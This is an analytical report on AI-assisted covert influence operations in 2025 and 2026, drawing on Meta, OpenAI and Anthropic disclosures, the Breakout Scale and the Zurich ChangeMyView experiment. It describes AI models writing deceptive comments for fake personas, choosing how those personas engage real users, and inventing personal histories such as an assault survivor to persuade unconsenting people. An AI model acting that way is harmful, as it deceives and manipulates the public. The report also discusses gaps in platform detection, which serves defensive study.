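### The Iranian network, according to Meta

The Iranian campaign has the best-documented audience. The Express Tribune reports that nearly 80,000 people followed its accounts, which were active in the first half of 2026. The accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, posted memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and promoted views critical of the Republican Party.

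Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published a month before the newspaper's investigation, describes a network that matches on all these points and is very probably the same one. The network's fake Americans included activists, students and graphic designers who claimed to live in cities such as Washington and San Diego. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of its Instagram accounts.

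If so, the Iranian network was small, since Meta removed only four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. It may have had more accounts on other platforms, but the thousands of accounts and the 80,000 followers don't belong to one huge Iranian swarm. Its Instagram accounts averaged about 2,600 followers each, so its audience probably came from a few popular meme pages.

Meta also describes the AI in much more modest terms. It reports that AI generated some of the network's content, but doesn't mention agents opening accounts, choosing actions or coordinating messages. Elsewhere in the report, Meta discusses agents that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and adapt to feedback, and says it had "not yet seen these capabilities deployed extensively at scale" by hostile groups.

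The officials could still be right. Meta can observe what an account does on its platforms, but the agent behind it may be running on a computer in Tehran. Researchers had the same problem on Moltbook, where very different setups could produce the same posts. Intelligence agencies may have had evidence from outside the platform. So far, what Meta has said publicly supports the claims about the network's origin, tactics and audience, but not the claim that agents ran it.

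The network's reach was unusual for a state-backed campaign. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* reports that Meta estimates the reach was "moderate", and a spokesperson describes the engagement as "meaningful but limited". The operators also wrote directly to prominent politicians and news outlets to propose working together, but none agreed. Axios adds that the tactics weren't especially novel.

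The follower count measures audience size and may overstate it, since it doesn't show how many followers were real people or saw the political posts. Someone who followed a meme page for the jokes may have scrolled past the rest. In 2016, a small group of users who largely agreed with the Internet Research Agency accounted for most exposures to its posts, and the same could easily be true here.

### Automated comments

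Meta did find heavy automation in a different network, which a commercial operation in Israel ran for several clients. The network had 1,044 Instagram accounts, 215 Facebook accounts and four Pages. Its operators set up main accounts that posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists in several countries. They then connected an AI company's model to clusters of fake accounts, which mass-produced relevant comments under the main accounts' posts to make them look popular.

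The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". AI does the job that scripted bots did in 2016, but its comments fit the posts. Meta doesn't indicate that the model decided which accounts to promote or what the campaigns should argue. The network's Instagram accounts had about 248,000 followers, but Meta doesn't separate the followers the comments attracted from those the main accounts would have gained anyway.

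The Jerusalem Post quotes Meta as reporting that AI is now part of automated systems that work "with minimal human intervention". Meta's full phrase is "with minimal human intervention per unit of output", and Meta says recent developments suggest a transition to such systems. The last four words change the meaning. If one person spends a week planning a campaign and software then posts 100,000 comments, each comment takes very little human work, but a person has still made all the important decisions.

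All the covert networks described in the report used generative AI in some form, so comparing them can't show whether AI increased their reach. Their audiences varied widely. One network from France and Spain, probably working for Russian clients, spent about $21,400 on advertisements, and its Pages had 184,200 followers. Another, from Russia, spent $6,400 and had about 200 followers each on Facebook and Instagram, despite having AI-generated experts who appeared in their own videos.

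### Adapting to a platform that fights back

The IO Factory campaigns could adapt but had no opponent. On Meta's platforms, the best-documented adaptation in 2026 came from Doppelganger, a Russian campaign run by people, which Meta has been removing since 2022. Doppelganger depends on volume and puts little effort into convincing personas. Meta reports that its automated systems usually block the campaign's advertisements before anyone sees them.

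In late January 2026, Doppelganger's activity stopped for more than a month. It returned in March with the same tactics and a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. Meanwhile, the organisations behind it had set up several smaller campaigns aimed at Armenia, Moldova, the United States and other countries. One posed as a research institute and ran opinion polls with leading questions, then advertised the results as real statistics.

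These changes involved choosing new countries, hiring contractors and inventing institutions. No published experiment has tested whether agents would make changes this ambitious after months of removals. IO Factory's manager couldn't switch to a different kind of campaign.

Meta concludes that constant pressure lowers the quality of such campaigns and reduces their reach. The new campaigns had fairly small audiences, from about 1,300 to about 20,000 followers. But Meta acknowledges that disruption tends to displace threats instead of eliminating them. An operation can therefore survive for years, even if no single set of accounts lasts that long, as long as someone keeps funding it.

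### Grading how far an operation spreads

In 2020, the disinformation researcher Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, proposed the Breakout Scale, which investigators can use to compare operations of such different sizes. It grades an operation by whether its material spreads beyond its own accounts to new communities, new platforms and finally the world outside social media.

| Category | How far the material has spread | Operation that OpenAI rated at this level in 2026 |
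|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A Chinese campaign about technology and tariffs |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms | – |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | A Russian campaign promoting a fake research institute, at the lower end |
| 4 | Into mainstream news media | – |
| 5 | To celebrities or other very prominent people, who repeat it | A Russian campaign in Latin America |
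| 6 | To a policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | – |

If 50 fake accounts post a forged letter on X and only reply to each other, the operation is in Category 1. If a newspaper then reports the letter as real, the operation moves to Category 4, even if the original posts had hardly any readers.

The scale is useful because investigators can observe most of these events soon after they happen, whereas changes of opinion are very hard to measure. But it measures how far a story spreads, which doesn't show whether people believe it. It is also sensitive to luck. An operation can rise a category overnight because one celebrity carelessly shares its content, while an operation that reaches a million sympathetic people on one platform may stay near the bottom.

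### People with a chatbot

OpenAI's reports from 2026 describe operations in which people stayed in charge. One of them, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China.

The first group was probably part of a social media team at a private company that worked for provincial governments. Its members asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, then posted the results on X as if they came from ordinary Americans. They also had ChatGPT edit reports on their work and write code to automate logins and interactions across platforms. Such code could run scripted bots, so it isn't evidence that AI agents were choosing what to do. ChatGPT refused the group's request to write inflammatory personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying.

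The second group produced short comments and cartoons that criticised US tariffs and technology policy. Its operators specified how many comments to produce, how long they could be and who should appear in the cartoons. OpenAI rated this campaign Category 1, and most of its posts received little or no visible engagement. X appears to have independently suspended some related accounts.

In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a campaign that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community based in Israel. The institute's website published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia and listed famous scholars such as Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. In one case, the site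 credited research on migration to an Australian professor of food chemistry.

The operation used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts advertising these articles. The posts typically got few views, although some of the operation's Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Meta used information from OpenAI to find and remove the institute's accounts on Meta's platforms. These were the accounts with AI-generated experts and about 200 followers on each service.

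In this case, the operators' use of OpenAI's chatbot for a minor task exposed a much larger operation. OpenAI's investigators started with some AI-generated posts and traced them to a website whose articles hadn't come from the company's models.

### The operation that spread furthest

The third report, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, appeared on 8 October and describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian campaign targeted Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted.

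AI also did little of this operation's public work. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them using its models to produce campaign material, although they did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

The campaign centred on a made-up research organisation, which the operators seem to have controlled through a fake persona called Mia Clark. The organisation recruited people in Latin America to do research. Antoniuk reports that these employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and that much of what the organisation published was their original work.

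This campaign's employees had real identities, local knowledge and honest intentions, which an operation can't get by posting more comments. An agent could perhaps recruit such people by email, but none of the simulations let operators try this. This is only one case, so it can't show that people spread propaganda better than agents do.

In their internal reports, the operators claimed that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but staff have an obvious reason to exaggerate their success to a boss. OpenAI can read these claims because the operators wrote them with ChatGPT. Checking them requires evidence from outside OpenAI.

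The Iranian campaign placed almost 100 articles in news outlets under the names of invented journalists and wrote comments in bulk. Getting an article past an editor puts propaganda in front of readers who already trust the publication. This avoids one of the main weaknesses of the Russian campaign in 2016, which had to compete with the news media for attention.

### When the model decided what each account did

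A case from 2025 resembles the simulations more closely. In *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms*, Anthropic described a commercial service that used its model Claude to manage more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook. Claude wrote comments and also decided whether a persona should like, share, reply to or ignore a real user's post, based on that persona's political views.

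This gave Claude much the same decision to make as an operator in Orlando and colleagues' simulation. People made the higher-level decisions, finding the clients, setting the political aims and designing the system that stored each persona's history. Claude therefore did the job that operators do in IO Factory, without taking on the manager's role.

The service ran at least four campaigns for different clients, and its personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. Nothing they posted went viral. Anthropic's investigators thought the service aimed for long-lasting accounts and steady engagement, so the lack of a viral post doesn't necessarily mean it failed. Still, letting a model make individual decisions was not enough to produce a large audience.

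In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) notes two cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report in which Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used it to produce articles in bulk. Drafting doctrine is higher-level work than commenting on posts, but it doesn't make a campaign more autonomous if people decide which parts to adopt and carry them out.

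The cases so far divide the work very differently:

| Operation | What the model did | What people did | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian accounts aimed at Americans | Nearly everything, according to officials; some content, according to Meta | Unclear | 79,400 followers, "moderate" reach |
| IntelEye | Controlled accounts and wrote comments | Bought the accounts and built the agents | Little success, according to the company |
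| Israeli commenting network | Wrote comments in bulk | Ran the main accounts and chose their messages | 248,000 Instagram followers |
| Commercial service using Claude | Wrote comments and decided when each persona acted | Set the aims and designed the personas | Tens of thousands of real accounts, nothing viral |
| Chinese campaign on tariffs | Wrote comments and drew cartoons | Chose the messages and ran the accounts | Category 1 |
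| Burke Institute | Wrote promotional posts | Built the institute and directed the campaign | Lower end of Category 3 |
| Russian campaign in Latin America | Mostly wrote internal reports | Ran the front organisation and did its research | Category 5 |

The operations in this list that left more of the work to a model didn't reach more people, and the campaign with the widest reach relied heavily on human work. But the operations differed in budget, aim and country, and investigators measured reach in different ways, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

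### The experiment on Reddit

In an experiment from November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum without telling its users. They told the moderators afterwards and identified 13 accounts, which had posted 1,783 comments in total.

The models sometimes invented personal histories. One account claimed to be a survivor of sexual assault, and another a trauma counsellor. Another model guessed posters' age, gender, location and politics from their earlier posts, and some comments used those guesses. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

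The draft *Can AI Change Your View?* reported that the researchers' comments changed posters' minds three to six times as often as ordinary users' comments did. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

The result is important because, unlike in most persuasion studies, the readers had chosen to be there, could ignore the comments, and had other people competing for their attention. The study also lasted about four months, far longer than DartPost's five days.

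There are good reasons not to apply the ChangeMyView result to influence operations, though. People who post there are already willing to reconsider their opinions, and a campaign on Instagram would reach far fewer such people. The comparison with ordinary users is also uneven, because their comments include jokes, questions and hurried replies, while each AI comment was an attempt to win the argument. A poster's public acknowledgement that a comment changed their view also doesn't show whether the change lasted.

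The comments also had no common political goal. Each one argued against the poster's view, so the experiment couldn't test whether many accounts can shift a community in one direction. The researchers reviewed every comment before it was posted, so the accounts weren't autonomous. If they rejected weak or embarrassing comments as well as harmful ones, an unsupervised system might have done worse.

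Velez and colleagues' hidden chatbot had almost no effect in eight weeks. It had to find chances to raise its subject in conversations about other things, whereas people on ChangeMyView had already raised the subject and asked for counterarguments. That difference probably explains much of the gap between the two results.

### Where the claims really conflict

In October 2026, a few weeks after the newspaper's investigation, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms at scale. This could be consistent with what the officials said. If a group of agents opened accounts, wrote posts and coordinated toward a goal that someone in Tehran or Beijing had set, the officials would call that an agent-run campaign. It wouldn't be a swarm if the accounts lacked lasting identities or didn't adapt to people's responses, and "relatively crude" campaigns may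 well have lacked both features.

Meta's statement about agents is also compatible with the officials' claims. Hundreds of agents could be running campaigns without the technology being in extensive use at scale, especially on platforms with billions of users. Meta was also describing hostile groups in general, including scammers and hackers.

The evidence about the Iranian network is the hardest to reconcile. Whether agents ran those accounts is a factual question that a definition of autonomy can't settle. The officials may have had evidence that Meta lacked or left out. Alternatively, a description of the campaigns as a group may fit some of them better than others, and the Iranian operation may have been people running a few popular pages with help from an image generator. Logs or instructions from the operators' computers would resolve this, as would a public explanation of how the investigators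 identified the agents.

DiResta also says that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that questions remain about whether such campaigns influence public opinion. Everything the officials described could be true without the campaigns having changed anyone's mind. None of the investigations measured opinions before and after, as Eady and colleagues did for 2016, and follower counts don't measure changes in opinion.

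### The operations nobody has found

Everything known about real operations comes from those that investigators caught or operators admitted to. This could make agents look less capable than they are if skilled operations are harder to catch. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 crude campaigns and 50 skilled ones are under way, and investigators catch 60% of the crude ones but only 10% of the skilled ones. Crude campaigns would then make up 30 of the 35 known cases, or 86%, despite being only half of the total.

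The same problem affects Meta's conclusion that its detection still works against campaigns that use AI. Meta says it found the networks in its report through their behaviour, technical traces and connections, which shows that these methods can catch AI-assisted networks. To know how often they do, we would need to know how many networks they missed.

Where investigators can look also affects what they find. OpenAI can see what people type into ChatGPT, so its reports describe people giving instructions to a chatbot. It can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that run locally, and the campaigns in the newspaper's investigation also used such models. AI companies may therefore be least able to observe the most autonomous operations.

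However, the possibility of undetected operations isn't evidence that capable swarms exist. A campaign could go unnoticed because its agents are very convincing, or because it is so small and dull that nobody looks. A campaign that shifted opinion substantially would also have to reach many people, giving users, journalists and platform staff more chances to notice it.

### What experts expect

Crichton expects agent-led campaigns to become more common as the technology spreads. Most known cases from 2025 and 2026 look like the hybrid operations that Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect to come first, but the officials' account suggests some groups have already gone beyond this hybrid stage.

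Meta thinks human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still prevent influence operations from fully automating, much as they do ordinary companies that adopt AI. It believes defenders have the advantage for now but will probably lose it eventually. It also thinks the next phase may depend less on content quality than on scale and speed of adaptation.

These forecasts are plausible but hard to test, because none gives a date or a probability for a specific event. A more useful forecast would predict, for example, whether a platform or government will publish logs by the end of 2027 showing that agents ran at least 1,000 accounts for six months without a person choosing their messages.
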